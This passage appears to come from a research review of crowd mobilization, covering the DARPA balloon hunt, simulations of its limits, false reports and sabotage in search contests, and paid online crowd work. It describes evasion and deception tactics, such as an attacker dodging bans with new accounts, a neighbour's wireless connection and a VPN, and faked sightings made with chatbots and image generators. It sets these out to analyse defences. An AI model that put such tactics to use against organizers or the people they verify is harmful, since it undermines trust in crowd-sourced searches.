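Gershon, Cryder and John (2020), in *Why Prosocial Referral Incentives Work*, found in two field experiments and a laboratory experiment that rewarding the person invited brought in more new customers than rewarding the person who sent the invitation. They attribute this partly to reputation, since an invitation looks more generous when the friend gains from it. In an earlier experiment, which Eddy and colleagues summarize, Schonlau and co-authors offered adults $15 or $30 for each friend they brought into a survey panel, and offered some of the friends $20 for joining. Combining the $30 referral payment with the joining bonus worked better than either alone.

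Under the MIT rule, a new recruit who found a balloon would already earn twice as much as the person who had invited them, so participants could present the link as an opportunity for their friends. Neither experiment tested a reward that depends on winning a contest, but together they suggest that the finder's $2,000 may have helped recruitment as much as the payments to recruiters did.

A coordinator could also pay people just for spreading the word. In a fundraising experiment by Castillo and co-authors, a company offered to donate money whenever a donor posted about the charity on Facebook. Naroditskiy and colleagues report that 37% of people posted for a $1 donation and 39% for $5. Each extra dollar the posts raised cost the company more than a dollar. Paying only for results, as the MIT team did, avoids that risk, but people have to share without knowing whether they will earn anything.

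### A campaign that reached 384,168 people

The largest of these experiments offered no money. In *Symbolic Incentives and the Recruitment of Volunteers for Citizen Science Projects*, Cicognani, Stein and colleagues studied the World Community Grid, whose members let scientists use their computers' spare capacity. The organizers e-mailed 384,168 members asking them to recruit friends. Members of three randomly chosen groups could earn badges for their public profiles, and a fourth group received the same request with no offer of badges.

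In three weeks, 112 members recruited 157 people, 57 of whom contributed computing time during that period. The badges more than tripled the recruitment rate, but only from about 1.5 to 5 recruits for every 10,000 people e-mailed.

The group that needed five recruits to earn its first badge brought in 63 people, compared with 44 and 36 in the groups that needed only one. Cicognani and colleagues conclude that an ambitious target makes people try harder. That is possible, but the statistical test treats every recruit as independent, even though one member in the experiment recruited 13 people. The number of successful recruiters hardly differed among the three groups.

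Recruitment was fastest on the day the e-mail went out, fell by about half the next day, and stayed below ten recruits a day after the sixth. A coordinator who sends a single message can therefore expect most of the response almost immediately, and little more from waiting another two weeks.

This campaign asked people to persuade a friend to install software that might look like a virus, which is harder than getting someone to watch for balloons. It also reached many members who had lost interest, since only 8.5% had contributed computing time in the week before. Both factors help explain why the response was so much weaker than in the Australian survey. Neither experiment came near the branching factor of 0.89 that Rutherford and colleagues estimated for the MIT team. With a branching factor of 0.25, referrals would add only a third to the number of people a coordinator finds by other means,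 even if the chains could continue indefinitely.

### Simulating the balloon hunt

Experiments of this kind are too small to show whether a crowd can cover a continent. To study that question, Rutherford and colleagues simulated the hunt in detail in *The limits of social mobilization*. They divided the continental United States into 7.8 million squares, each one kilometer across, and populated them using census data.

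Each simulation run starts with a group of recruits at MIT, as many as the real team recruited directly. When a recruit becomes active, the program checks for balloons within two kilometers. The recruit then tells 400 passive participants, who will report a balloon near them but won't recruit anyone. The recruit also brings in a random number of active recruits, usually none but occasionally many. Each new active recruit waits a random time and then does the same. The run ends when the crowd has found all ten balloons or no recruits are left to act.

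The researchers used two rules to decide where each new person lives. For 5.5 out of every 8 friends, the chance of a friendship is inversely proportional to the number of people who live closer. A friendship is therefore 1,000 times as likely when 1,000 people live closer as when a million do, and two people 50 kilometers apart are much more likely to be friends in Montana than around New York. The other 2.5 friends can live anywhere in the country, in proportion to population.

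The inputs came from several places:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First recruits | 164 | The balloon hunt |
| Active recruits per person after that | 0.89 on average | Fitted to the balloon hunt |
| Delay before a recruit acts | 1.5 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5.5 days | An e-mail marketing campaign |
| Where friends live | 5.5 in 8 by closeness, 2.5 in 8 anywhere | A blogging site |
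| Distance within which a person notices a balloon | 2 km | Studies of mobile phone movements |
| Passive participants per active recruit | 400 | The number of friends of very active Facebook users |

In 500 runs with these values, the crowd found all ten balloons 89% of the time. The median successful search took 2.3 days, close to the roughly 48 hours the MIT team took from the start of recruiting. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that the MIT result was not a fluke and was plausible without mass media.

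The simulated searches had no deadline, so the 89% is not the chance of winning a race. Half of the successful searches took longer than 2.3 days, so the chance of finding every balloon within that time was only about 45%, even with favorable assumptions.

Some searches took so long because delays varied widely. A few very slow people raise the average delay to 1.5 days. In the model, half of the recruits act within about nine and a half hours, but about one in six takes more than two days. If the only path to a remote balloon runs through one of these slow people, the search has to wait. In runs that failed, the last recruits could take years to act.

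Geography is the other obstacle, because people in a large city have most of their friends nearby and tend to recruit others from the same city. The search then covers the same streets repeatedly while rural areas go unsearched. Rutherford and colleagues tested this by placing a single balloon in each of 5,000 random locations. Balloons in thinly populated places took far more recruits to find, and the crowd missed them more often. Thinly populated areas usually border other thinly populated areas, so few people nearby can pass the message in.

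To address both problems, the researchers suggest that coordinators pay extra for recruits who live far away or respond quickly, and for people with many connections. The MIT team paid by position in the chain, so a recruiter earned the same for a neighbor as for a friend in Alaska.

### The people who never signed up

The most important assumption is the number of passive participants. Rutherford and colleagues varied this number and the distance at which people notice a balloon, and found that a reasonable chance of success required at least 200 passive participants per active recruit and a distance of at least two kilometers. In this model, the people who actively recruit others can't find the balloons by themselves.

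There is good evidence that passive participants existed, since half of the balloons reached the MIT team through people outside its recruitment trees.

But the evidence doesn't support a number as high as 400 passive recruits per active recruit. The researchers chose it as an upper limit because they wanted to model successful mobilizations. It assumes that every active recruit tells as many people as a very active Facebook user has friends, and that all of those people would report a balloon to the right team. Starting with 164 people and a branching factor of 0.89, a completed search averages about 1,500 active recruits, and so about 600,000 passive ones. DARPA estimated 350,000 for all the teams together. The website had only about 23 visitors per sign-up, although people could know about the hunt without visiting.

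The assumption that people notice balloons within two kilometers is also generous. Phone data suggested that people move within one or two kilometers over half a day, but they don't necessarily see everything in that area. Since area grows with the square of distance, someone who notices balloons only within one kilometer covers a quarter as much ground.

Rutherford and colleagues therefore describe the hunt as close to the limit of what social mobilization can do. Success required many well-connected people, friends in distant places and a large unseen audience together, and even with all three, more than one search in ten failed.

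The researchers' claim that mass media weren't necessary is harder to accept. Their model has no newspapers or television, but they acknowledge that media coverage would show up as passive participants. The model has 400 passive participants per recruit, so it may already include the effect of coverage in outlets such as the *New York Times*.

The match between 2.3 days and the real result is also weaker support than it seems, because the researchers took the number of first recruits and the branching factor from the hunt and set the number of passive participants high enough for the search to succeed. The delays and friendship patterns came from elsewhere, so the agreement isn't guaranteed, but too many passive participants could compensate for delays that are too long. A stronger test would be to fix all the inputs and then predict the result of a different contest, such as the CLIQR Quest.

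Rutherford and colleagues also asked where a target would be hardest to find. Across 10,000 simulated searches, the chance of recruiting somebody in a given square rose with its population and leveled off at about 10,000 people per square kilometer. They then assumed that crowds make a target harder to notice, and based the strength of this effect on how wages and crime increase with city size. Under this assumption, targets were easiest to find at between 1,100 and 13,500 people per square kilometer, so it would be easier to hide in Midtown Manhattan than in the small seaside city of Asbury Park, New Jersey.

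The idea is sensible, but the assumed penalty produces the result. If difficulty rose only in proportion to population, the penalty would cancel out of the formula and dense areas would be the easiest places to search.

### When people refuse across party lines

Everyone in the balloon simulation is equally willing to join. Rutherford and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Impossible by Conventional Means*. They simulated FiftyNifty, a 2017 campaign by an MIT group to recruit people in all 50 states to contact their political representatives.

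The simulation starts with 1,000 Democrats in the Massachusetts county that includes Cambridge. It keeps the delays from the balloon model and a branching factor of 0.9, and uses Facebook data on friendships between counties to decide where recruits live. Recruits can't live in the same state as their recruiter. Friends share politics three times out of four, adjusted for how their county voted in 2016. Someone with the same politics as the recruiter always joins, while someone with opposite politics joins with probability 1 − α, where α measures polarization from 0 to 1. The campaign succeeds if every state has at least one participant.

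Success became steadily less likely as polarization rose. In a county whose vote is evenly split, a quarter of the people a recruiter invites have opposite politics. When α is 1, they all refuse, and the branching factor falls from 0.9 to 0.675. The 1,000 starters then lead to about 3,100 total participants instead of 10,000. The drop is this large because each refusal also removes everyone that person would have recruited.

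Small Republican states suffered most, and Wyoming was the hardest to reach. The odds of success also depended on where the campaign started. At moderate polarization, Alaska was the best starting state and Delaware the worst. Campaigns did better when they started in states whose residents have friends spread evenly across the country, with a correlation of 0.54. The starting state's political makeup didn't explain the difference. *Social mobilization and polarization can create volatility in COVID-19 pandemic control* later simulated a campaign that started with 50,000 Democrats in New York City and found a similar pattern. With full polarization, the campaign recruited the largest share of people on the East Coast and the smallest in the middle of the country.

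The direction of the main result follows from the assumptions, since letting people refuse can only reduce recruitment. Rutherford and colleagues didn't estimate α from FiftyNifty or any other campaign, so the simulation doesn't show how much polarization reduces recruitment in practice. They also modeled a political campaign with the branching factor from a balloon hunt, although a campaign probably gives people less reason to invite their friends. But the same arithmetic applies to any request that part of the public would reject, whether because of politics, fear or distrust of the organizer.

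### Choosing which sources to trust

Teams had to collect and check sightings as well as recruit people to look. According to *Bandit strategies in social search* (Chen, Rahwan and Cebrian, 2016), entrants had collectively sent DARPA the correct locations of all ten balloons by minute 362 of the hunt. The MIT team won at minute 532. For the nearly three hours in between, no team had gathered all ten locations and separated them from the wrong ones.

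The three researchers treated this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull on an unfamiliar machine gives information about it but uses up time that the gambler could spend on the best machine so far. In the balloon hunt, the machines are sources of reports, such as Twitter or a rival team willing to trade. Pulling a lever means submitting one of a source's locations to DARPA and waiting to hear whether it is right. The total search time is

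(number of submissions × waiting time) + (number of sources × time to reach a new source)

The simulation compared several strategies. A "greedy" team nearly always uses the source with the best record so far and occasionally tries one at random. A team using "interval estimation" ranks each source by the top of the plausible range for its accuracy, which tends to favor sources it has tried less. Suppose one source has been right once in two attempts and another 25 times in 50. Both have been right half the time, but at 95% confidence the top of the range is about 91% for the first and 63% for the second, so the team tries the first source again.

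The best strategy depended on how the researchers spread the correct locations among the sources. When they spread everything evenly, no strategy was clearly best. When some sources were better than others and only a few reports mentioned certain balloons, as in the real hunt, interval estimation did well whatever confidence level the team chose, while greedy teams could match it only with the right settings. When reports of every balloon were equally common, greedy teams did best because they wasted less time reaching new sources. Since a team rarely knows which situation it is in, Chen and colleagues recommend staying mostly with the best source found so far.

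The actual submissions fit the idea that a team needs both information and judgment. Higher-ranked teams weren't reliably better at telling true locations from false ones, but they tended to submit more locations, and a measure combining volume with accuracy was closely related to rank. This after-the-fact pattern doesn't show that any team followed one of the simulated strategies.

The researchers took the model's number and mix of locations, and its average time between submissions, from the hunt. They had no data on how long it took to reach a new source, so they tried a range of values. They also assumed that every source had the same number of reports and that any team could use any source. In reality, the MIT team's recruits were a source that its rivals couldn't use, and the purpose of the payments was to build that source.

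The most important assumption is that someone reliable will check each answer. DARPA told teams how many of the locations they submitted were correct, so a team could test a source by submitting its reported location and waiting briefly. A coordinator looking for a missing child has nobody to confirm reports this way and must send someone to look, so each wrong report leads to a wasted trip.

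## False reports and sabotage in search contests

At least two-thirds of the balloon sightings sent to the MIT team were false, by either of two published counts. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* says the team received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, by Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), gives 62 true reports out of 186. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, although Cebrian of the MIT team worked on both.

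Cebrian said years later that "the real challenge in the 2009 balloon competition was filtering out misinformation", according to Harris's *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* (2015). He had said little about it at the time because he wanted to promote the recursive payments.

### Why people sent false reports

The team paid the $2,000 finder's reward only for correct locations, so someone who just wanted the money had little reason to invent a balloon. But they also risked nothing by guessing wildly, since anyone could report for free and the team didn't penalize wrong reports.

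Rival teams had a reason to lie because only one team could win, and any time MIT spent on an imaginary balloon helped the others. DARPA found that some false reports were honest mistakes about other red balloons, but that many were deliberate and systematic attempts by teams to confuse their competitors. Well-meaning people then repeated the false reports. The Nerdfighters ran a misinformation campaign alongside their own search. In Royal Oak, Michigan, someone launched a decoy balloon, accompanied by a person posing as a DARPA official.

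Sabotage also occurred in later contests. Rutherford and colleagues report that saboteurs in the Tag Challenge attacked the website of the winning team, CrowdScanner, and impersonated the team on social media, threatening the credibility it relied on.

Recruiting more people doesn't solve the problem of false reports. There were only ten balloons, so once the people near them had reported, further recruits could add only duplicates and mistakes. Recruits bring in other recruits without any work by the organizers, but the organizers still have to check every report. If MIT's 200 reports had arrived evenly over the hunt, the team would have had to judge one every two or three minutes. Chen and colleagues consider the effort of checking reports comparable to that of getting people to contribute, and note that models of crowdsourcing often leave out checking.

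### How teams checked sightings

The MIT team had no time to build software for checking reports and no trusted people to send out, so its members read the reports and looked for inconsistencies. Real balloons were in public places and usually drew several reports. Invented balloons also drew several, because liars sent the same location repeatedly, but these reports tended to be identical. People who had seen a balloon described the place in slightly different ways, by its address, the nearest crossroads or a landmark.

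The team also compared each reported location with the sender's IP address, which gives a rough idea of where a computer is. One report of a balloon in Florida came from an IP address in the Los Angeles area. Photographs also helped identify false reports, because DARPA had not announced that each balloon would carry a DARPA banner and have an attendant. Most faked pictures showed a balloon from a distance, without a banner or an attendant.

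When it could, the Georgia Tech team (GTRI) checked a report by telephoning the person who sent it, on the theory that lying is harder in conversation. It also called businesses near other sightings, with mixed results. The team believed that its promise to give the prize to charity discouraged false reports, but it had no way to test this.

The iSchools team took most of its sightings from public websites, so it had to judge sources that had no interest in helping it. It discounted messages from new Twitter accounts with no followers and gave more weight to established users whose photographs carried location data. When a rival team accidentally published a true sighting in Scottsdale, Arizona, and then tried to claim it was in another state, the iSchools analysts worked out who had posted it and roughly where that person lived. They then matched the photograph to other pictures of a park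 near the person's house.

The most direct way to check a sighting was to send someone to look. The iSchools team called students, relatives and friends who lived near doubtful sightings. They confirmed a balloon in Portland, Oregon, and ruled out the Royal Oak decoy and a faked photograph from Providence, Rhode Island. DARPA found that teams that could send people typically had confirmation within two hours of the first report. That was fast, but still a large part of a hunt that lasted under nine hours, and the method depended on having someone nearby.

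### The Shredder Challenge

False balloon sightings wasted time but left the true sightings intact, whereas attackers in DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge could destroy other people's work. DARPA shredded five handwritten documents, posted images of the pieces online and offered $50,000 to the first team to reconstruct enough of them to answer questions about their contents. The easiest document was in about 200 pieces and the hardest in more than 6,000.

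Cebrian joined a team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), which put the puzzles on a website where anyone could move the pieces. If the team won, it would pay $1 to the person who made each correct match, 50 cents to that person's recruiter and 25 cents to the recruiter's recruiter. Federal News Network reported that the team recruited 3,500 people in a week. In *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving* (2014), Stefanovitch, Alshamsi and colleagues examined the log of every move and found that only 2,106 users had moved a piece. On each puzzle, at most a tenth of the users made half of the progress.

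This crowd was good at correcting honest mistakes. When somebody broke a correct link on the third puzzle, other users restored it within two minutes 79% of the time and within an hour 94% of the time. The team solved three puzzles in four days and rose to second place.

The attacks began about two days into the fourth puzzle. By then, 342 users had spent 38 hours and made 39,299 moves. One attacker undid their progress in 55 minutes with 416 moves, first by scattering the assembled pieces and then by piling pieces on top of one another, which was harder to repair. The team took the site down for 12 hours and restored a saved copy. A later attack lasted 72 minutes, including a 54-minute pause during which users tried and failed to repair the damage, and the team had to restore the puzzle again.

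The crowd recovered from one smaller attack without help. A single attacker broke 88 correct links in 133 seconds, using 190 moves. Sixteen users restored 86 of the links in 199 seconds, but they needed 628 moves and about eight times as much working time as the attacker.

The team restored the pieces from a saved copy, but work did not return to its earlier pace. Of the users who had worked on the fourth puzzle before the attacks, 98% returned at least once, but no new users joined, and the crowd took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks as before the attacks. When the contest ended, the crowd had completed only about a tenth of the puzzle, and the team finished sixth. Stefanovitch and colleagues concluded that the attacks did harm mainly by driving people away.

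The team's defenses may explain part of the slowdown. Harris reports that the team limited users to one move every 30 seconds and made registration compulsory, which would have slowed even enthusiastic users. The fourth puzzle was also about twice as large as the third.

The team believed it was facing a large group, and the attacker claimed in an anonymous e-mail that he had recruited helpers on the message board 4chan. The log contains eight attacking accounts, which probably belonged to just two people. If anyone came from 4chan, they did negligible damage.

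Harris interviewed one of the two, a programmer whom Harris identifies only as Adam and who had entered the contest with a friend. Adam had discovered that the site let users select many pieces and move them at once. Blocking his accounts and IP address didn't stop him, because he opened new e-mail accounts, used a neighbor's wireless connection and hid his location with a virtual private network. About three years after the contest, Stefanovitch traced him through an e-mail address he had used in the first attack.

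Stefanovitch and colleagues had assumed that the $50,000 prize motivated the attackers. Adam told Harris that he hadn't expected to win and described the attack as mischief. He had also checked the rules and found nothing against it.

### Paying recruiters to check reports

In *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, Naroditskiy and colleagues propose making recruiters responsible for checking the reports of the people they bring in. In their model, a certain share of people send false reports whatever the payments are, for example because they are mistaken. A recruiter can check a report at a fixed cost and always learns the truth. A recruiter who passes on a false report without checking it pays a penalty.

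Let *c* be the cost of a check and *t* the share of reports that are true. Passing on an unchecked report leads to the penalty with probability 1 − *t*, so recruiters will check if the penalty is at least

c / (1 − t)

They must also expect to earn enough to make checking worthwhile. Under the MIT rule, the finder's recruiter gets a quarter of the money set aside for a balloon, and only if the report is true. The whole sum for the balloon must therefore be at least

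4c / t

If a check costs $20 in time and travel, the smallest amounts that work are:

| Share of reports that are true | Penalty | Total reward per balloon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | $200 | $89 |
| 1 in 3 | $30 | $240 |
| 1 in 10 | $22 | $800 |

The penalty has to be high when most reports are true, because a recruiter who skips the check will rarely have to pay it. If most reports are false, recruiters pay for many checks before one earns them anything, so the reward has to be high. By the paper's count, one in three of MIT's reports was true, and a reward of $240 would have been enough. The team was offering $4,000, though recruiters could collect their share only if the team won.

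Naroditskiy and colleagues also prove that, among rules that pass a fraction of the reward up the chain, halving it at each step requires the smallest total reward. If everyone passes on a share *a* of the money that reaches them, the finder's recruiter keeps *a* × (1 − *a*) of the total. This is largest when *a* is one half, which leaves the recruiter a quarter. Passing on a third or two thirds would leave about 22%.

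This result supports the MIT payment rule, but for a purpose other than the team's. The team charged no penalties, checked the reports itself, and learned of half the balloons from people who had no recruiter. A recruiter in London also can't check a report from a park in Oregon for $20.

Penalties are also hard to collect from strangers who joined for free. A liar could use a false-name attack, posing as his own recruiter to confirm his own report. Naroditskiy and colleagues acknowledge that someone outside the chain would then probably have to check the report, and they leave deliberate lying to future work. Websites such as Wikipedia rely partly on contributors' reputations instead, but as UC San Diego's *Making Crowdsourcing More Reliable* points out, volunteers recruited on the spot have no reputation yet.

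### When attacking a rival pays

*Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) analyzes deliberate attacks as a game between two teams competing for one prize. Each team either works in private or opens its task to a crowd. A crowd is likely to make more progress, but the rival can see that progress and attack it. An attack costs the attacker a fixed amount and sets the victim back by a fixed amount.

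Suppose both teams use crowds, the prize is $50,000 and an attack costs $10,000. The leader is ahead by less than one attack can undo. If both teams attack, the leader stays ahead. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | Trailing team attacks | Trailing team holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks | $40,000, −$10,000 | $40,000, $0 |
| Leader holds back | $0, $40,000 | $50,000, $0 |

The trailing team wants to attack only if the leader doesn't, while the leader wants to attack only if the trailing team does, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The trailing team attacks 20% of the time, so the leader's expected loss from holding back is 20% of $50,000, or $10,000, which equals the cost of attacking. The leader attacks 80% of the time, so the trailing team gains nothing on average by attacking. The trailing team wins only when it attacks and the leader doesn't, which happens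 4% of the time (20% × 20%).

In this model, making attacks harder helps the weaker team. If better security raises the cost of an attack to $25,000, the leader attacks only half the time, and the trailing team also attacks half the time. There is still one attack on average, but the trailing team now wins 25% of the time, and the leader's expected payoff falls from $40,000 to $25,000.

In the paper's results, attacks that can fail stop altogether once they cost more than the prize multiplied by the chance of success. With a 30% chance of success, the threshold would be $15,000 in this example. Cebrian, a co-author, went further than this result when he told Harris that the expected outcome is for everyone to attack, however difficult an attack is.

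The surprising result about security also depends on the leader being able to protect itself by attacking. UCSD couldn't do that, because it didn't know who the attacker was and its main rivals worked in private. The model covers a private team facing an open one, and predicts that the private team will attack whenever doing so would put it ahead. But Adam didn't expect to win, so the model doesn't explain his attack either. An organizer should expect some attacks from people who gain nothing from them, and better security may well deter those people.

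The model is more useful for deciding whether to open a task to the public. Both teams do best to use crowds if an attack can undo less than half of what the best possible crowd would achieve, and to work in private if an attack can undo more than half and takes few resources. Opening a balloon hunt to the public is fairly safe because false reports leave the true ones intact. Opening a jigsaw puzzle is much riskier because anyone can scatter the pieces. The winners of the Shredder Challenge kept their work private, using software to suggest matches and people to check them.

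Rivals who expect to meet again may have more reason to hold back. Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues found in *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game* (2014) that repeated contests can leave the players better off overall when attacks take little effort and do little damage. Rivals in a one-day hunt have little reason to think about the next contest.

### Checking from a distance

A remote coordinator with no trusted people on the ground is in much the same position as the MIT team, but without DARPA to confirm the right answers. Most of MIT's checks are also easier to defeat now. Identical wording no longer exposes false reports, because a chatbot can describe one false location in 20 natural-sounding ways. IP addresses can also be hidden, as Adam did with his in 2011.

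An ordinary photograph from a stranger is now weak evidence that anything happened. In 2009, a convincing fake required skill with image-editing software, or a real balloon and someone willing to dress up as the attendant. Current image generators can produce a plausible picture of a balloon in a park from a short description, including the banner and the attendant if the faker knows to ask for them.

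Even with image generators, a photograph is still good evidence if it shows something a faker couldn't know, such as the code on a Tag Challenge suspect's shirt. This protection ends once an honest finder posts the picture publicly. It also requires someone to have put a code there beforehand, so it can't help in searches for a missing child or a fugitive. A coordinator can ask for a new photograph that includes a number they have just chosen, which stops people from reusing old pictures but not from generating new ones.

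Checks are more reliable when the coordinator chooses the witness. GTRI picked the businesses it telephoned, so a liar couldn't easily arrange the answer. A coordinator could do the same from another country if a business near the reported sighting is open and willing to help. It could also send a second recruit to look, but the teams that made two-hour checks in the balloon hunt could find someone close to the sighting, and a new network may have nobody within reach.

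The second recruit to check a report may also lie, or may be the first checker under another name. Suppose one person in five would confirm a false report. Two independent checkers would both confirm it 4% of the time, but one person using both names would do so 20% of the time. A coordinator that pays anonymous strangers can't easily tell whether two checkers are the same person.

Mistakes are also harder to undo when recruits do physical work instead of reporting what they see. UCSD could restore its puzzle from a saved copy, but nobody can restore a stolen parcel or a badly assembled machine that way. Dividing the job so that no recruit handles another's work limits the damage any one person can do, but the coordinator then has to check each part separately, which makes the job take longer.

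## Paying strangers to act, not only to look

Anyone who reported a balloon had already come across it and needed only a minute to send the message. Most tasks are more demanding, and people may have to work for hours, travel to a particular place, or coordinate with others. These demands slow a mobilization or limit its size, though by very different amounts.

### Answers within seconds

Researchers have measured speed most precisely in paid online work. In *VizWiz*, Bigham, Jayant and colleagues (2010) tested an iPhone app that let blind people photograph something, ask a question about it aloud and get answers from workers on Mechanical Turk. Eleven people asked 82 questions, such as what a can contained or what temperature an oven was set to. The first answer took 133 seconds on average, and each question got an average of 3.3 answers, which cost about seven cents in total. The first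 answer was correct 87% of the time, counting "this image is too blurry" as correct when it was true. About a third of the questions couldn't be answered from the photographs.

The 133 seconds doesn't include the time before the question was sent. The software could start recruiting workers when a user began to take a picture, about 78 seconds earlier, so the full time was closer to three and a half minutes. It also posted up to 64 times as many jobs as it needed, which kept them near the top of the website's list. It gave workers old questions to answer so they would stay until a new one arrived.

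In a later one-day test with three users, the software kept four to ten workers busy around the clock, and the average wait for a correct answer fell to 27 seconds. The pool cost $4.67 an hour, or about $112 for the day. The users asked only 15 questions, so each question cost about $7.50 instead of seven cents. The pool could have supplied 700 answers an hour. A standby crowd costs the same whether or not it has work, so it is cheap per task only when the coordinator has plenty of tasks.

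In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) cut the delay further by paying people to wait. Under their retainer model, a worker earned between half a cent and one cent a minute for keeping a web page open while doing other things. A chime and a pop-up message alerted the worker when a task was ready. When the wait was five minutes or less, about half of the workers responded within two seconds and about three-quarters within three or four.

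Longer waits made people less reliable, and only 49% completed the task when the limit was half an hour. Among workers who had agreed to wait up to ten minutes, a three-cent bonus for responding within two seconds raised the share who did so from 25% to 61%.

The paper's title refers to the two seconds it took to call back people who had already agreed to wait. Finding them took much longer. In one test, a new worker typically arrived every 49 seconds. At that rate, it would take about 80 minutes to assemble 100 different people, and the first would have left long before the last arrived. Bernstein and colleagues usually had between eight and 15 people on call at once, and they warned that thousands of users might exhaust the supply of workers.

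Later work cut the delay to half a second, according to *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012). Services open to the public at any hour have been slower. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) describes a chat assistant run by online workers. Its first reply took 72 seconds on average, and in about one conversation in eight the user waited more than two minutes. Keeping enough people on retainer day and night would have cost too much for a small service.

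AI models can now answer questions about photographs, so these experiments are useful mainly for measuring how fast people respond. They also show how far software can coordinate people who never talk to one another. In another test, Bernstein and colleagues had a handful of workers search a ten-second video for the best still photograph. Once a third of them had spent two seconds in the same quarter of the video, the software discarded the rest of the video, and repeated this until one frame was left. The typical video took 11.6 seconds, compared with 13.6 seconds for the first worker to finish alone. A slower method, in which some workers chose frames and others voted on them, took 42 seconds and seemed to produce somewhat better photographs.

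Software could run this process without a manager because every worker had the same job and the program could detect when workers agreed. Few larger projects meet both conditions.

### Hiring an organization

*Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes earlier Stanford work that divided larger projects into a fixed sequence of tasks and hired an online expert for each. The teams designed prototypes and made animations in half the work time of self-managed teams. But when members of the same group tried this on open-ended projects, the teams kept failing, because nobody could list all the tasks in advance.

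Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017), in *Flash Organizations*, therefore gave the hired strangers roles, teams and bosses, and let anyone propose changes to the plan. Three outside leaders, none of them experienced in managing online workers, each received a budget and six weeks to make something:

| Leader | Product | Spending | Median time per automated hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical student | App for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital | $46,191 | 13 min 40 s |
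| A team of card-game makers | Storytelling card game with its own app | $6,650 | 12 min 30 s |
| An employee of the consulting firm Accenture | Website for planning workshops with clients | $36,604 | 15 min 13 s |

To fill a role, the software e-mailed a list of people with the right skill. The first to respond had ten minutes to read the description and accept, then completed an orientation of less than five minutes and started work. The median automated hire took 13.7 minutes. When leaders chose and interviewed people themselves, the median was 15 hours. Conventional employers take between 14 and 25 days.

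The 13.7 minutes, like the retainer model's two seconds, covers only the last step of recruitment. Everyone on the lists was already a member of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and had completed a one-to-three-hour test job that an expert then reviewed. A coordinator without such lists could still post a job in minutes, but would have to either vet people first or accept whoever came.

Together, the three organizations hired 93 people, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. That averages about 35 hours and a little under $1,000 per person. The median number of people working at the same time was only five, so each project was more like a small firm that uses many temporary specialists than a crowd.

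All three leaders had a finished product within six weeks, and independent experts judged each product to be at least average for its kind. The Accenture project succeeded partly because the teams agreed on a less ambitious website when its leader feared running out of time and money. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether an ordinary contractor would have done the work faster or more cheaply.

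Valentine told Stanford News, in *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*, that the system lets "anyone with an internet connection" form an organization. The leaders in the study also had the vetted lists, help with the software when they needed it, and, in two of the three cases, tens of thousands of dollars from the researchers.

### What the leaders did

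People directed the workers that the software found. The medical student began by interviewing an Android developer and asking her to draft a plan. When the team had an early version of the app, he showed it to local users and learned that it didn't suit the most serious injuries. He sketched new screens, and his team leads turned the sketches into 15 more tasks.

He also needed someone who understood American medical privacy law, but found nobody suitable on Upwork. He hired a web security engineer in Egypt to study the law and put the engineer in touch with a compliance officer at the local university. An online marketplace can supply only the skills its members have, and the leader found the missing expertise through his local contacts.

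The card-game makers hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards, then realized the verses sounded like the work of 12 different people, so they hired another poet to give the set a single tone. At Accenture, the leader replaced a team lead who was struggling to make a plan. He put one of the man's teammates in charge and let the man go on programming.

These were responses to problems nobody had foreseen. A typical organization changed its plan four times a day, and the three made 566 changes in all. Team leads proposed 68% of the changes, the overall leaders 22% and other workers 9%. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but the order here matches its breakdown by project.) The leaders differed widely in how much they delegated. The medical student made 7% of his project's changes, while the Accenture employee made 67%.

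The hierarchy was also dense, with 22 team leads for the other 71 workers, or about one for every three. Some leads did ordinary work too, but a coordinator who wants strangers to build something complicated should still expect to spend a large part of the budget on people who organize the others.

### What more pay buys

A coordinator may not be able to make up for weak supervision by paying generously. In two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, in which the pay on offer shapes people's idea of what the work is worth. Those who earned more also valued their work more highly, so they felt no more motivated than those who earned less.

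How workers were paid mattered more than how much they were paid. Those who had to meet a quota did better work for less money than those paid a fixed amount per item.

Later experiments found other ways to improve accuracy. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), quoted in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), compared many incentives for people making judgments online. The control group averaged 2.08 correct answers, and two payment rules each raised that average by almost half an answer. One rule penalized workers who disagreed with their peers. The second, the Bayesian truth serum, also took account of how workers expected others to answer. Social and psychological appeals had no measurable effect.

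In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) ran randomized experiments on Mechanical Turk and found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks. Mason and Watts varied how much people earned for the work rather than rewarding them for doing it well, so the two findings are compatible. A bonus for quality can help only if extra effort improves the result. It would not have helped VizWiz workers looking at a photograph too dark to show anything.

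To reward quality, a coordinator also needs a way to recognize it. In online work, the coordinator can give several people the same question and compare their answers. But a parcel is delivered only once, so the coordinator has to rely on a report from the recipient or some other check.

These experiments can't show how much it would cost to get people to travel or take risks. Their participants were already at a computer, looking for small jobs. A few cents more might persuade them to answer another question, but someone deciding whether to cross a city has to consider the fare, the lost afternoon and whether the stranger will pay. The work also carried no risk of arrest, a deterrent that criminal recruiters have to overcome. Offering more money probably gets more physical work done too, but the price has to be much higher.

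### Tokens for iris scans

World, an identity project formerly called Worldcoin, persuaded people to travel by giving cryptocurrency tokens to those who let a device called an Orb scan their irises. The offer drew crowds in Kenya in 2023, until the government suspended the project.

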